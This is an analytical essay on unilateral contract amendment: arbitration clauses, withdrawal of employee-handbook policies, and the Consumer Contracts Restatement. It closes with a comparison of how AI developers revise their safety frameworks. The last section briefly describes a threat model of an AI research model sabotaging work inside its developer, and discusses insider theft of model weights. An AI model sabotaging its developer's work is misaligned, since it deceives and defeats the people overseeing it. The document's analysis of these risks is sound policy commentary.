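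Charlotte Metro's clause would probably fail in Maryland because, like Continental's, it promised only the notice the law required. Charlotte Metro gave better notice than Continental did, but under *Cheek* a company's conduct cannot cure a defect in the power it reserved. Continental's clause would probably survive in North Carolina, where its original arbitration term would bring later changes to arbitration within the "universe of terms".

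Riggs also doubted that the notice had given Phillips a real chance to refuse. The email's title announced an online statement and changes to agreements, but the message did not warn Phillips that she would lose her right to a jury trial unless she acted. If she had followed the links, she would have found a right to opt out within 30 days of opening the account or of the mailing of the notice, "whichever is sooner". Read literally, that deadline had passed in 2014. Closing the account would not clearly have helped either, because the new term applied to closed accounts. The majority said that Phillips had missed the 30-day window but did not address the words "whichever is sooner".

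Berger thought customers who dislike a company's terms can move to a competitor, and that companies need an efficient way to update their contracts. Riggs cited research suggesting that consumers often do not realise they have agreed to arbitrate or understand what arbitration means. Consumers who do not understand arbitration terms cannot easily use them to choose a bank.

A Wisconsin appeals court had considered a similar amendment in *Pruett v. WESTconsin Credit Union* (2023). That credit union's original agreement also required lawsuits to be filed in its home county, but the judges treated arbitration as an addition that the credit union could not make on its own.

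*Pocket Arbitration!* (2026), an article in the *North Carolina Law Review*, argues that Berger's use of *Badie* contains a logical error. *Badie* rejected an arbitration amendment to a contract with no terms on where to resolve disputes, but that does not mean a contract with such a term must allow an arbitration amendment. A term that only selects the county for a lawsuit preserves the right to a jury, while arbitration removes it. The article also argues that good faith should have prevented the credit union from applying the amendment to existing claims. Both criticisms are persuasive, but lower courts in North Carolina must follow Berger's opinion.

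### Posting new terms in Illinois

Companies may need to do even less in Illinois. The law firm Masuda Funai describes *Miracle-Pond v. Shutterfly* (2020), in which a federal judge applied Illinois law to an online photo service. One plaintiff had opened an account in August 2014 and clicked "Accept" on terms that Shutterfly could revise by posting a new version. Under those terms, continued use of the service would count as acceptance.

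Shutterfly posted an arbitration clause in May 2015. The plaintiff kept ordering its products and last used her account in April 2019. When she sued under the state's biometric privacy law, the judge sent her claim to arbitration, noting that Illinois law lets parties agree in advance that one of them may change the contract without notice. The judge also relied on her continued use of the service, so the ruling does not settle whether the clause would bind a customer who left before it was posted.

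Masuda Funai contrasts this with two 2020 rulings in which federal judges in Minnesota and Massachusetts refused to enforce arbitration clauses added by the company behind HelloFresh. The company had promised to notify customers of changes to its terms and failed to do so properly, whereas Shutterfly had promised only to post its new terms. In the Minnesota case, which applied New York law, the company had sent customers a promotional email that linked to the updated terms but did not explicitly say they had changed.

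## Asmus and Demasse: ending a published company policy on notice

The Shutterfly customer clicked "Accept" on some terms, but companies also make promises by announcing a policy to their whole workforce, without asking anyone to sign or click anything. Courts in many states will enforce some of these policies as contracts, but they disagree about how a company can end one.

Unlike most employees in the arbitration cases, someone who relies on such a policy wants the company to keep its promise, so she gains nothing if a court calls the promise illusory.

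### Promises that employees accept by working

Courts often treat such a policy as a unilateral contract, in which one side makes a promise and the other accepts by acting rather than promising something back. A reward for finding a lost dog works this way. An employer might promise job security, which an employee accepts by staying when she could have left. In return, the employer gets a more stable workforce.

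Much of a typical handbook, such as the opening hours, contains no promises. In *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital* (1999), the Illinois Supreme Court applied a three-part test to decide which handbook statements form a contract. The statement must contain a promise clear enough for an employee to reasonably believe it is an offer. The employer must have distributed it so that the employee knows what it contains and reasonably takes it as an offer. The employee must start or continue working after learning of it.

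### Pacific Bell's employment security policy

The California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) concerned a policy that Pacific Bell, a telephone company, issued to its managers in 1986. The company said it would offer reassignment and retraining to managers who kept meeting its expectations, even if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would maintain the policy as long as there was "no change that will materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement".

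In January 1990 Pacific Bell's chief executive warned managers that the company might not be able to keep the policy. In October 1991 the company announced that it would end the policy on 1 April 1992 so that it could operate more flexibly and compete better. Under the replacement programme, managers whose jobs the company eliminated had 60 days to find another post there or leave. Those who left could receive severance benefits if they signed a release of their claims. Managers who stayed received better pensions.

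Sixty former managers sued. The fifty-two who had signed releases lost. The other eight won in the federal trial court, which held that Pacific Bell could not end the policy unless the change it had named occurred. Pacific Bell chose not to offer further evidence of such a change. The federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, then asked the state court whether an employer could end such a policy even if the named change had not occurred.

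By four votes to three, the California Supreme Court held that it could. Both sides accepted that the policy had become a contract, so the judges did not have to decide that. Justice Chin, for the majority, set three requirements for ending a policy of indefinite length:

- it must have been in force for a reasonable time;
- the employer must give reasonable notice;
- the change must not interfere with employees' vested benefits.

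Chin did not set a minimum for how long a policy must be in effect or how much notice an employer must give before ending it. Pacific Bell had kept its policy for about six years and gave at least five months' notice of its end date, in addition to the warning in 1990. Chin thought this was more than enough.

The arbitration cases lacked the first requirement. Without it, an employer could announce a job security policy while rivals were recruiting, wait for its staff to turn down other offers, and then give notice to end the policy.

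### Why the promise was not illusory

The managers argued that the promise would have been illusory if Pacific Bell could end it unilaterally. Chin replied, following Corbin's treatise, that a promise is illusory only if it leaves the party making it with an unlimited choice. An employer's power to end a policy is not unlimited if it must use that power fairly and give reasonable notice, and Pacific Bell had to follow the policy until it ended.

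If Pacific Bell had eliminated a manager's job in February 1992, after announcing that the policy would end, it would still have owed her an offer of reassignment and retraining. Notice therefore secured a period of real protection, as in *Laclede*, because a promise of job security restricts the employer every day it is in force.

An employer can reduce the value of that protection by waiting. If it wants to eliminate jobs in October, it can announce the end of the policy that month and eliminate the jobs the following April. The managers in *Asmus* kept their jobs longer than that, for at least two years after the policy ended.

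Pacific Bell did not mention notice or vested benefits when it stated the policy. The majority supplied these limits on ending the policy from the general law on contracts of indefinite duration. A Texas court would have looked for them in the amendment clause.

### The condition Pacific Bell had named

Chief Justice George, writing for the three dissenters, thought Pacific Bell should have kept to its own condition. He argued that if a contract names a future event that will end it, the contract binds the parties until that event happens, even if they cannot know when or whether it will.

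Chin avoided this rule by finding that nobody could reasonably measure the condition. In his view, a future event gives a contract a definite length only if it is "ascertainable" and necessarily ends the contract. Pacific Bell had told its managers that the condition referred to events beyond its control, such as major changes in the economy or public policy. Chin thought that was too indefinite to restrict the company's power to end the policy.

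George had plenty of evidence against this. In its explanation to managers, Pacific Bell had also called the condition "a serious financial situation" and denied that it was an "easy out". Its lawyers had called it "a specific economic standard" in the Ninth Circuit. At the California hearing they conceded that the condition had not occurred, which they could hardly have known without a way to measure it. Large companies routinely assess their earnings and rate of return. California judges had also enforced looser terms, such as one that kept a distribution agreement in force as long as the goods found "ready sale" on the West Coast.

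The dissent is right about the condition. Some cases might have been hard to judge, but here Pacific Bell had accepted that the condition was not met. The majority's approach also encourages vague drafting, because an employer can reassure its staff with a condition that sounds demanding, then end the policy as if the condition did not exist. A company that promises to keep a policy until a fixed date cannot do this. Pacific Bell conceded that it could not have unilaterally cancelled a policy of definite length.

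George also objected to the timing of the withdrawal. Pacific Bell had offered job security in good times to keep managers who might have found work elsewhere, then took it away when the market changed and they needed it most. Notice only partly answers this objection, because five months to look for work in a bad market may be worth less than a job offer the manager turned down when the market was good.

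The two sides also disagreed about policies with no such condition. George would have let an employer withdraw the policy for new recruits, but would have required existing employees to agree and receive something in return. Chin thought employees accepted the new programme by continuing to work under it, much as the judges had reasoned in *Blair*. He also held that the employer did not have to provide anything beyond continued employment. George pointed out that the treatise passage Chin cited for this rule was about whether mutual promises bind both sides, not about changes to an existing contract.

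The better pensions might have counted as payment for the change. The majority did not need to consider this, and George thought a factual question remained about whether the managers had accepted the offer.

### Michigan's reason for allowing withdrawal

George called the Michigan Supreme Court's *In Re Certified Question* (1989) the leading case for the notice rule. Kenneth Bankey had been a salesman at Storer Broadcasting for thirteen years. Storer's 1980 personnel digest provided for discharge for cause, but in January 1981 the company revised it to make employment at will. Storer dismissed Bankey that March for poor performance, and a jury awarded him $55,000. The federal appeals court asked the Michigan court whether an employer could make this change without ever having told employees that it reserved the right to.

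The Michigan judges held that an employer could end a published policy if it gave reasonable notice to all affected employees. Justice Griffin, who wrote the main opinion, did not rely on the theory of unilateral contracts. He thought it artificial to suppose that an employer and employee consider renewing their contract every morning. Michigan enforced these policies, even without an agreement, because the employer benefited from a loyal and cooperative workforce. An employer that withdraws the policy loses that benefit, so the reason for enforcing the policy no longer applies.

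Griffin also wrote that a policy can have value without being permanent. Union agreements typically expire after a few years, and workers still value the job security in them. But he insisted on proper notice, writing that a policy announced with fanfare should not end with "a pennywhistle trill at midnight". He also warned against bad-faith changes, such as temporarily suspending a policy to fire one person. The federal courts still had to decide how this affected Bankey's award, including whether Storer had given reasonable notice.

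This reasoning is coherent in Michigan, where the obligation could arise without the employees' agreement. It is harder to use in California, where an implied promise of job security has the same standing as an express contract term.

A contract lawyer could still defend the notice rule by reading the original promise more narrowly. Griffin quoted a version from an Alabama case, in which the employer promises not to dismiss anyone without cause unless it changes the policy first. An employer that changes the policy is acting within that promise, so it does not need consent. This reading suits Storer's policy, which had no fixed duration, but not Pacific Bell's, which stated how long it would last.

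### Consent in Arizona and Illinois

In 1999 the Arizona Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Demasse v. ITT Corporation*, by three votes to two. ITT Cannon, a defence contractor in the Phoenix area, had a rule, apparently in all five editions of its handbook, that it would lay off its newest hourly workers first. The 1989 edition added a right for the company to "amend, modify or cancel" the handbook, and employees signed to confirm that they had received and understood it and would comply.

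From 19 April 1993, ITT based layoffs on ability and documented performance instead. Ten days later it laid off three of the six workers who eventually sued, and the other three lost their jobs over roughly the next nine months. In each case ITT kept people with less seniority.

In its question, the Ninth Circuit assumed that the seniority rule was part of the workers' contracts. On that assumption, Justice Feldman held that to change the contracts, ITT had to offer the change, get the workers' agreement and give them something in return. These requirements applied to both the 1989 amendment clause and the 1993 change. ITT had made a binding promise without reserving a power to change it, and could not acquire that power later just by printing a new handbook.

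Feldman did not accept continued work as consideration. Otherwise, he wrote, an employer's threat to break its promise would count as consideration for releasing it from that promise. Continued work did not show agreement either, because a worker would then have to resign to keep her rights. She had to know about the new term and how it affected her existing rights, and then take a positive step to accept it; signing to acknowledge receipt of the 1989 handbook was not enough.

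He also argued that a power to withdraw the promise unilaterally would make it illusory, since an employer could revoke job security and dismiss the worker on the same day. That is a good objection to a power that requires no notice, but a much weaker one to Michigan's rule, under which a withdrawal without reasonable notice has no effect. Feldman is more convincing when he points out that contract law does not normally excuse people from promises that have become inconvenient. ITT had chosen to offer seniority rights, and it could still freely update most handbook terms because they are not contractual promises.

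In dissent, Vice Chief Justice Jones objected that the workers would now keep the seniority rule indefinitely, whereas a union agreement usually lasts three years. Workers at the same plant would also have different rights depending on when they were hired. Jones thought ITT had given consideration by continuing to provide jobs when it could have cut back or closed the plant. He also thought the workers, who had known since 1989 that the policy might change, had accepted the change by staying. Feldman replied that keeping the plant open could count as consideration only if the two sides had bargained over it.

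Justice Martone, the other dissenter, read the promise as giving each worker seniority rights for as long as every other worker had them. He thought this restrained the employer, which would "have to think long and hard" before taking a valuable benefit from 10,000 people to disadvantage one of them. That restraint would protect a worker the company wanted to single out, but it is less help to long-serving workers as a group, because a company planning layoffs may want to end a seniority rule so that it can dismiss them.

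The Illinois Supreme Court also required an employer to give employees something in return for a change. Holy Cross Hospital's 1971 handbook listed length of service among the factors for choosing which employees to discharge for economic reasons. In 1983 the hospital added a disclaimer that its policies could change and did not form a contract, and in 1991 it discharged four nurses hired before the disclaimer. Justice Miller held that the disclaimer did not bind the nurses because the hospital had given them nothing for it.

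The nurses had worked for eight years after the disclaimer, longer than the notice period in any of the other cases. Under Michigan's rule, the hospital would have had a strong argument if it had properly notified them of the change. In Illinois, the eight years did not matter because they could not supply the missing consideration. The ruling in *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital* let the nurses continue a lawsuit that the trial judge had dismissed, but did not decide whether the hospital had broken the policy. Chief Justice Freeman agreed with Miller about the missing consideration and dissented only on a separate claim for promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can protect people who relied on a promise.

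### What "vested" adds to "accrued"

A vested benefit is a right the employee has already earned, so the employer cannot take it away by changing the policy. Unlike an accrued claim, it may exist before any payment is due and before anyone has done wrong. Courts do not always distinguish "vested" from "accrued"; a footnote in Griffin, for example, refers to benefits "already accrued or 'vested'".

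Suppose an employer promises $1,000 for each completed year of service, payable when the employee leaves, and makes clear that she earns each payment at the end of the year. After she has completed two years, the employer gives notice that it will end the policy in six months. She has already earned $2,000. She can't claim it while she still works there, but the employer must pay it when she leaves, even if that is ten years later. She earns nothing for any year that begins after the policy ends. The policy's terms determine whether she gets anything for the unfinished year.

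Pacific Bell's managers did not build up job security in this way. Chin wrote that no court had treated a job security policy as vested for private-sector employees. After 1 April 1992, a manager with six years under the policy therefore had no more protection than one with six months. Protection depended on whether the company eliminated the job before or after that date.

George thought the managers' right was vested because Pacific Bell had to honour the contract once it existed. But every binding promise creates a right that is vested in that sense, so under his definition the third requirement would prevent a company from withdrawing any such promise without consent.

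Justice Levin suggested a compromise in a separate opinion in the Michigan Supreme Court. An employee who had worked for a significant period under a discharge-for-cause policy might deserve some remedy if the employer changed the policy and then dismissed her without cause. This would give weight to her years of service without making the policy permanent. Levin did not say what the remedy should be, because the parties had not argued the point, and it would be hard to put a value on partly earned job security.

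Whether a right is called vested also depends on the type of benefit and the state. Jones noted that in an earlier case, Arizona's judges had treated pension rights as vested from the day employment began. But he did not think the right to a particular order of layoffs was vested.

### Which approach courts have favoured

In the decade after Michigan's ruling, more courts adopted the notice rule than the consent rule. In *Asmus*, Chin cited decisions from seven other states and a federal court in New York for the notice rule, and George criticised similar decisions from five more states. For the consent rule, George cited courts in Alabama, Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois, Ohio and Wyoming. These lists include some lower courts, and George thought several of the courts that adopted the notice rule had not really analysed the question.

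The count dates from 2000 and does not show how the decisions were shifting. Four of the six decisions for consent came between 1997 and 1999. Utah and Vermont chose notice in 1998 and 1999, and California's own case was decided by one vote.

George argued that courts that let employers end a policy on notice had mostly relied on the Michigan ruling or on employers' need for flexibility, while those that applied the ordinary law on changing contracts had required consent. He was right that Chin's contract reasoning was thin. The practical concern is still serious, because an employer that can never end a policy without every employee's agreement may decide not to publish one. Martone predicted this in Arizona. Feldman answered that an employer can state clearly at the outset that its handbook promises nothing.

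The disagreement may be narrower when a company reserves from the start the right to change a policy, as AI developers do with their safety frameworks. Miller limited his ruling to employers that had not reserved such a right, and Feldman's case involved an employer that had tried to add one later. Griffin quoted an earlier Michigan opinion suggesting that employees who know policies can change have no legitimate expectation that any particular policy will last. But a company that reserves an unlimited right to change its promise is open to the objection that succeeded in *Dumais*.

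## Where the rulings agree and divide, on one set of dates

The court set the limits on ending Pacific Bell's policy. In most of the other cases, the company had written some limit into its amendment clause, and the judges had to decide whether that limit was enough.

The table compares the main rulings. "Binding" means that the court accepted the company's promise as real, and "illusory" means that it did not.

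| Ruling | Notice required by the clause | Past events protected | Who receives notice | Result | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Halliburton* (2002) | None for amendments; 10 days for termination | Known claims from amendments; accrued claims from termination | Not stated in the quoted terms | Binding | Texas |
| *Carey* (2012) | Written notice, no waiting period | None | Employees | Illusory | Texas |
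| *Henry & Sons* (2016) | None in advance for revisions; 30 days for termination | Accrued claims, on the ordinary reading | Employees | Illusory | Texas |
| *Whataburger* (2022) | 30 days | Accrued claims | All employees | Binding | Texas |
| *Blair* (2002) | Copy of material changes, no waiting period | None | Employees | Binding | Pennsylvania |
| *Sisneros* (2006) | Notice, no waiting period | Accrued claims | Employees | Binding | New Mexico |
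| *Flemma* (2013) | 10 days | Filed claims | Current employees only | Illusory | New Mexico |
| *Peleg* (2012) | 30 days | Filed claims | Employees | Illusory | Texas, in a California court |
| *Casas* (2014) | Posting by 1 December for changes on 31 December | Accrued claims, by implication | Employees, through notices at company locations | Binding | California |
| *Baker* (2014) | 30 days | None | Employees | Illusory | Missouri |
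| *Holloman* (2006) | 30 days, for changes on 31 December only | Filed claims | Employees, through notices at stores | Binding | Maryland |
| *Johnson* (2025) | Whatever the law required | None | Cardholders | Illusory | Maryland |
| *Canteen* (2024) | Whatever the law required | None | Credit union members | Binding | North Carolina |
| *Asmus* (2000) | None stated; the court required reasonable notice | Vested benefits, by implication | Employees | Binding until the company ended it | California |

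The length of the notice period is a poor guide to the result. Companies both won and lost with clauses that gave 30 days' notice, and also with clauses that had no waiting period. Protection for accrued claims is a better guide, since *Henry & Sons* is the only case in the table in which a company had promised it and still lost.

### One underpayment under different clauses

Suppose a company underpays an employee on 1 March. On 20 March it announces that from 30 March it will no longer arbitrate wage claims, including claims about earlier pay. The employee files for arbitration on 15 April. In one version, the company learns of the underpayment on 10 March, and in the other, it learns on 5 April.

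| Claims the clause protects | Version one: company learns on 10 March | Version two: company learns on 5 April |
|---|---|---|
| Accrued claims | Old terms | Old terms |
| Known claims | Old terms | New terms |
| Filed claims | New terms | New terms |

Halliburton's Texas amendment term follows the middle row, and its termination term probably follows the top one. Under the wording Halliburton sent to Flemma, the employee would have lost the old terms in both versions unless she filed before 30 March.

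Neiman Marcus and Bristol Care each had to give 30 days' notice, so a change announced on 20 March could not have taken effect until 19 April, four days after she filed. At Neiman Marcus she would have kept the old terms because the company exempted filed claims. Bristol Care made no exemptions, so on the Missouri court's reading it could have abandoned her arbitration on 19 April. CarMax and Circuit City could not have changed their terms before 31 December, and the change would not have applied to an employee who filed in April.

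Under Scott's clause in *Blair*, the outcome in both versions would depend on whether she kept working there after she received the new terms.

These outcomes don't match the rulings on whether each promise was illusory. On its ordinary reading, the Henry & Sons policy would have protected this employee in both versions, but the court called the company's promise illusory. The Texas Supreme Court upheld Halliburton's programme, although its amendment term would not have protected her in version two.

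### The four disagreements

The courts disagree most directly about whether notice is enough on its own. DeMichele and Bales report that in *Morrison v. Circuit City Stores* (2003), the Sixth Circuit applied Ohio law and enforced an agreement that Circuit City could change only on 31 December, after 30 days' notice. The court relied partly on section 77 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts for the view that 30 days' notice is sufficient consideration by itself. But the fixed date also restricted Circuit City, so the case did not test whether notice alone was enough. *Baker* tested that question, and the employer lost. In the table, courts upheld no arbitration agreement that depended on a waiting period alone.

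Which past events to protect is harder to derive from contract law. New Mexico requires protection for accrued claims, the Texas Supreme Court has accepted protection for known claims, and some lower Texas courts have accepted it for filed claims. Section 77 doesn't settle which is right, since even a clause that protects only filed claims can meet its test. Courts that require more are deciding how much protection is fair, which is a reasonable question but goes beyond whether the company promised anything.

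Whether judges may add a missing limit often decides the case. California judges will imply an exemption for accrued claims unless the contract contradicts it. North Carolina's court implied a limit on the subjects a company can change, but not on the dates those changes cover. The Fifth Circuit refused to imply any limit in *Carey*, and the majorities in Maryland and Missouri rejected narrower readings that the dissenting judges favored. An implied limit helps the company by keeping its promise binding despite the gap in its drafting, and it gives the next employee something to rely on if the company tries to apply a change to her past claim.

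Courts also differ on what it means when an employee or customer stays after the terms change. The Third Circuit treated the need for employees' acceptance as a limit on the employer's power, even though they could accept simply by staying. Texas courts count staying as agreement to the new terms, but still ask whether the promise was illusory. The Fourth Circuit majority was not persuaded that cardholders' freedom to close their accounts limited Continental's power. In *Demasse*, Arizona rejected the idea that employees accept new terms by staying, but in 2023 it accepted a version of that idea for bank customers.

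### What scholars would change

DeMichele and Bales propose that judges check an arbitration agreement for adequate notice of changes, then for consideration, and finally for fair terms. They suggest that an employer could put the new terms in pay envelopes and apply them after ten working days. They are more doubtful about website postings and emails, because the employer may be unable to show that anyone saw them.

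They would let changes apply only to claims filed after the effective date, and would read this limit into a clause that omitted it. The employee who filed on 15 April would therefore get the new terms in both versions. They cite Halliburton's amendment term as support, but that term protected known claims and would have helped her in version one. Their proposal would stop an employer from changing the rules during a hearing, but not after reading a complaint.

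In *They Can Do What!?*, Alces and Greenfield (2010) were more worried about expectations that had already formed. They argued that a change can badly harm the weaker party even if the contract expressly allowed it. *Pocket Arbitration!* quotes their example of a card company that applies an interest rate increase to existing balances. They considered this a clear case of bad faith, because the company was taking back an opportunity it had given up. The same reasoning supports keeping the old dispute terms for the March underpayment, whether or not the company knew about it.

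Horton (2010), in *The Shadow Terms*, thought that better limits would not solve the problem. He argued that customers have little reason to compare dispute terms if companies can rewrite them later. This was his reply to defenders of standard contracts, who often argue that informed customers push companies to offer good terms. When a court rejects a term, the company amends it again, writing for judges rather than customers. Horton called this a "private conversation" between companies and courts, and proposed ending companies' power to amend procedural terms unilaterally.

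A ban would be much simpler than deciding which clauses protect which claims. It would let companies keep changing prices and services, where flexibility matters more. But unless it made an exception for improvements, it would also stop a company from cutting arbitration fees without every customer's agreement.

*Pocket Arbitration!* also favours a statutory ban in principle, although it notes that the wasteful litigation Horton feared has not yet appeared in North Carolina. Pamela Phillips eventually avoided arbitration anyway, because Charlotte Metro waived its right to arbitrate her claims in a November 2025 class settlement. Charlotte Metro kept that right against everyone outside the settlement.

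### The Restatement of Consumer Contracts

The American Law Institute took a middle course in its Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts, whose final text dates from 2024. Weise (2025), in *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts and the "Totality of the Circumstances"*, reprints section 3, which covers changes to standard terms in a continuing relationship. The business must show that the consumer received:

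- reasonable notice of the new term and a reasonable chance to review it;
- a reasonable chance to reject it and continue under the old term;
- reasonable notice that continuing without rejecting it would count as acceptance.

The consumer must then agree to the change, or keep taking the benefit of the contract after the time to reject the change ends. A contract can replace the right to stay on the old terms with a right to leave "without unreasonable cost, loss of value, or personal burden". Businesses must also propose changes in good faith. Each change must be fair given circumstances the parties did not anticipate, and must not undermine a promise that was part of the basis of the original bargain. A general warning that terms may change is not enough notice.

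Continental's posting of a new agreement on its website would probably fail this test. But section 3 does not expressly exempt accrued claims. If a bank overcharged a customer on 1 March and gave her proper notice on 20 March, and she did nothing, the new terms could govern her claim. Her best argument would be that it was unfair to change the terms for a charge the bank had already made.

In *Cornell v. Desert Financial Credit Union* (Lopez, 2023), Arizona's Supreme Court adopted a draft of section 3 on similar facts. Eva Cornell opened her accounts in 2018 under terms that the credit union could change. The credit union added arbitration in February 2021 and announced the change in an orange-and-blue banner on her March statement. Cornell saw the banner twice but did not click the link to the new terms. She could have opted out by 30 April and kept her accounts. On 5 May she brought a class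 action over overdraft fees.

Lopez held that a change like this can bind a customer who has not read it, if the notice and the chance to opt out were reasonable and the original terms had warned of future changes. He did not decide whether the banner was good enough. He distinguished *Demasse* because that court had assumed that ITT and its workers had a lasting two-way contract, and because the original terms had not reserved a power to amend. A bank and its customer, by contrast, make a new contract each day through offer and acceptance.

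This is much like the daily renewal that Justice Griffin had found artificial in Michigan. It also suggests a limit that Lopez did not discuss. If each day brings a new contract, the April terms should govern only April's fees, and the March contract should still govern the March fees.

The Restatement's reliance on notice is surprising given who drafted it. According to McCoy (2025), in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, one of the Restatement's three reporters had co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure, and another had found that almost nobody reads online terms. The reporters first tried to make "salience" the central idea, meaning whether a term affects the buying decisions of a substantial number of consumers. Under that approach, courts could have struck down harsh terms that were not salient, however clearly the company had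 disclosed them.

Consumer groups and state attorneys general objected that courts had never used the concept of salience, and that proving it could require expensive market evidence. The American Law Institute dropped it from the main rules, and notice became important again. McCoy, who advised on the project, concludes that properly notified customers can still lose rights through terms they never read, and that the defences are often hard to prove. An opt-out helps more than notice alone, but only customers who understand what they are losing are likely to use it.

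### The objection from the Federal Arbitration Act

Companies can also argue that federal law forbids courts to apply these limits more strictly to arbitration than to other promises. They rely on the Supreme Court's *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Clark* (Kagan, 2017). A power of attorney authorises one person to act for another. Kentucky's highest court had held that the person acting could sign away the other's rights to a court and a jury through an arbitration agreement only if the power of attorney expressly allowed it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Clark*, the justices held by seven votes to one that this rule singled out arbitration and violated the Federal Arbitration Act.

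Courts may still use defences that apply to contracts generally, but not rules that "apply only to arbitration" (opinion quoted in Hawkins, 2017). Daly and Taticchi (2017), in *Supreme Court Confirms Federal Arbitration Act's Broad Preemption of State Law*, note that the Act also overrides rules that "covertly" disfavour contracts with the defining features of arbitration agreements.

This objection applies most strongly to Maryland's approach, because Maryland courts require separate consideration for a promise to arbitrate. A card company could fairly ask whether those courts would also require it for the company's term on late fees.

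The reply is that the rule against illusory promises is ordinary contract law. Courts have considered whether a promise was illusory in cases that did not involve arbitration: *Laclede* concerned propane, *Light* a promise not to compete, and *Demasse* the order of layoffs. Maryland courts can also cite the judge's limited role when a company asks to compel arbitration.

This reply is convincing where a company could abandon arbitration whenever it liked, since a promise to sell propane on those terms would fail too. It is weaker for requirements that courts developed in arbitration cases, such as the Texas rule in *Henry & Sons* that a company must give advance notice even when its changes cannot affect accrued claims. *Kindred* did not involve an amendment clause, so it doesn't settle how far courts can go in restricting such clauses.

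Some judges avoid the problem by looking for consideration elsewhere in the employment relationship. DeMichele and Bales describe *Kelly v. UHC Management*, in which a federal court in Alabama found it in the employer's implied promise to "not fire you on the spot if you sign this agreement". This approach treats arbitration like any other term of the job, but it also lets an employer bind its staff to arbitration while keeping an unrestricted right to change its own obligations.

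## How Anthropic and OpenAI reserve and use the right to revise their frameworks

AI developers also reserve the right to change their published frameworks, and some use it often. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, replaced its framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Both companies say who must consider a change, but neither promises a waiting period or exempts models it has already trained or released.

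### Anthropic's amendment clause

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until 2026 the policy relied on if-then rules, which required Anthropic to have certain protections in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required the board of directors to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Anthropic had to write changes into the document before implementing them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept these rules and added some detail. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed the timing. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same clause as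 Version 3.0.

| Version | Who decides | When the public text must change | What Anthropic must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Board, after consulting the Trust | Before implementation | The update, in the document itself |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves in consultation with the Trust | "before any changes take effect" | Differences from the previous text, in a change log |
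| 3.0 (February 2026) and 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 2.2 | "prior to or on its effective date" | As in 2.2 |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member who oversees the policy. The Trust must be part of the discussion about an amendment but cannot veto it.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised very little notice, since it could comply by posting the new text an hour before it took effect. Version 3.0 removed the requirement to give advance notice. The difference is small in practice, but Anthropic had used its amendment power to loosen a limit on that power, as Halliburton may have done with its arbitration programme. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not mention this change.

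None of these clauses addresses existing models. Once a new version takes effect, it governs everything Anthropic does, including what it does with older models. This can add or remove duties. Version 3.0 introduced regular Risk Reports, which must cover every publicly available model, including those released under version 2.2, but it also ended the older duties for those models.

### What the change log records

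An employee whose arbitration terms change can at least compare the old and new documents if she has kept both. Anthropic makes this easier for outsiders by keeping old versions of its policy on its website. Anthropic (2026) also provides marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for the three small updates that followed version 3.0. It lists none for version 3.0, where readers would find one most useful because that version rewrote the whole policy.

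The change log is uneven in the same way. The entry for version 2.0, the October 2024 update, has more than a page of explanation under separate headings. The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to a post about it. To find the new wording on notice, a reader has to compare the two amendment clauses.

The log and the website can also describe the same change differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025. According to the log, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. Anthropic thought the commitment added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. Instead, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to stricter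 safeguards. The website's summary mentions this new promise but not the dropped commitment.

Anthropic was more forthcoming in 2024, when it published version 2.0 of its policy and reported several instances in which it had not fully complied with the original. For instance, it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also not designed the evaluations in one area to establish the required safety margin.

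The new version extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, though relaxing a rule soon after breaking it invites suspicion. Still, Anthropic judged its earlier conduct, including the late evaluations, by the rules in force at the time and published the result.

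### May 2025: fewer insiders to guard against

Anthropic replaced version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, after 44 days. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections.

Part of ASL-3 concerns the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. Version 2.1 expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people inside the company working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

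The second exclusion, for sophisticated insiders, was wider than it sounds because Anthropic defined sophistication by access rather than skill. An insider counted as sophisticated if she had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. An engineer who worked with those systems every day would qualify even without training in espionage. The standard still covered employees without such access, who would find the weights much harder to steal.

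Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. The main danger it wanted ASL-3 to prevent was many people using an unguarded model to help make weapons. It thought a general way around the model's safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights, and added that few employees could steal them anyway. The other danger, from AI systems that do research, mostly involved a model sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights.

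This is a reasonable account of which danger is more likely, but it is weaker on how bad a theft would be, because the damage doesn't depend on the number of possible thieves. One employee could pass the weights to a criminal group or publish them, and Anthropic could not then repair the safeguards as it can when users find a way around them.

Version 2.2 made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet shortly before that standard would determine whether Anthropic could release Opus 4. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not put in place, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were not possible, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its weights.

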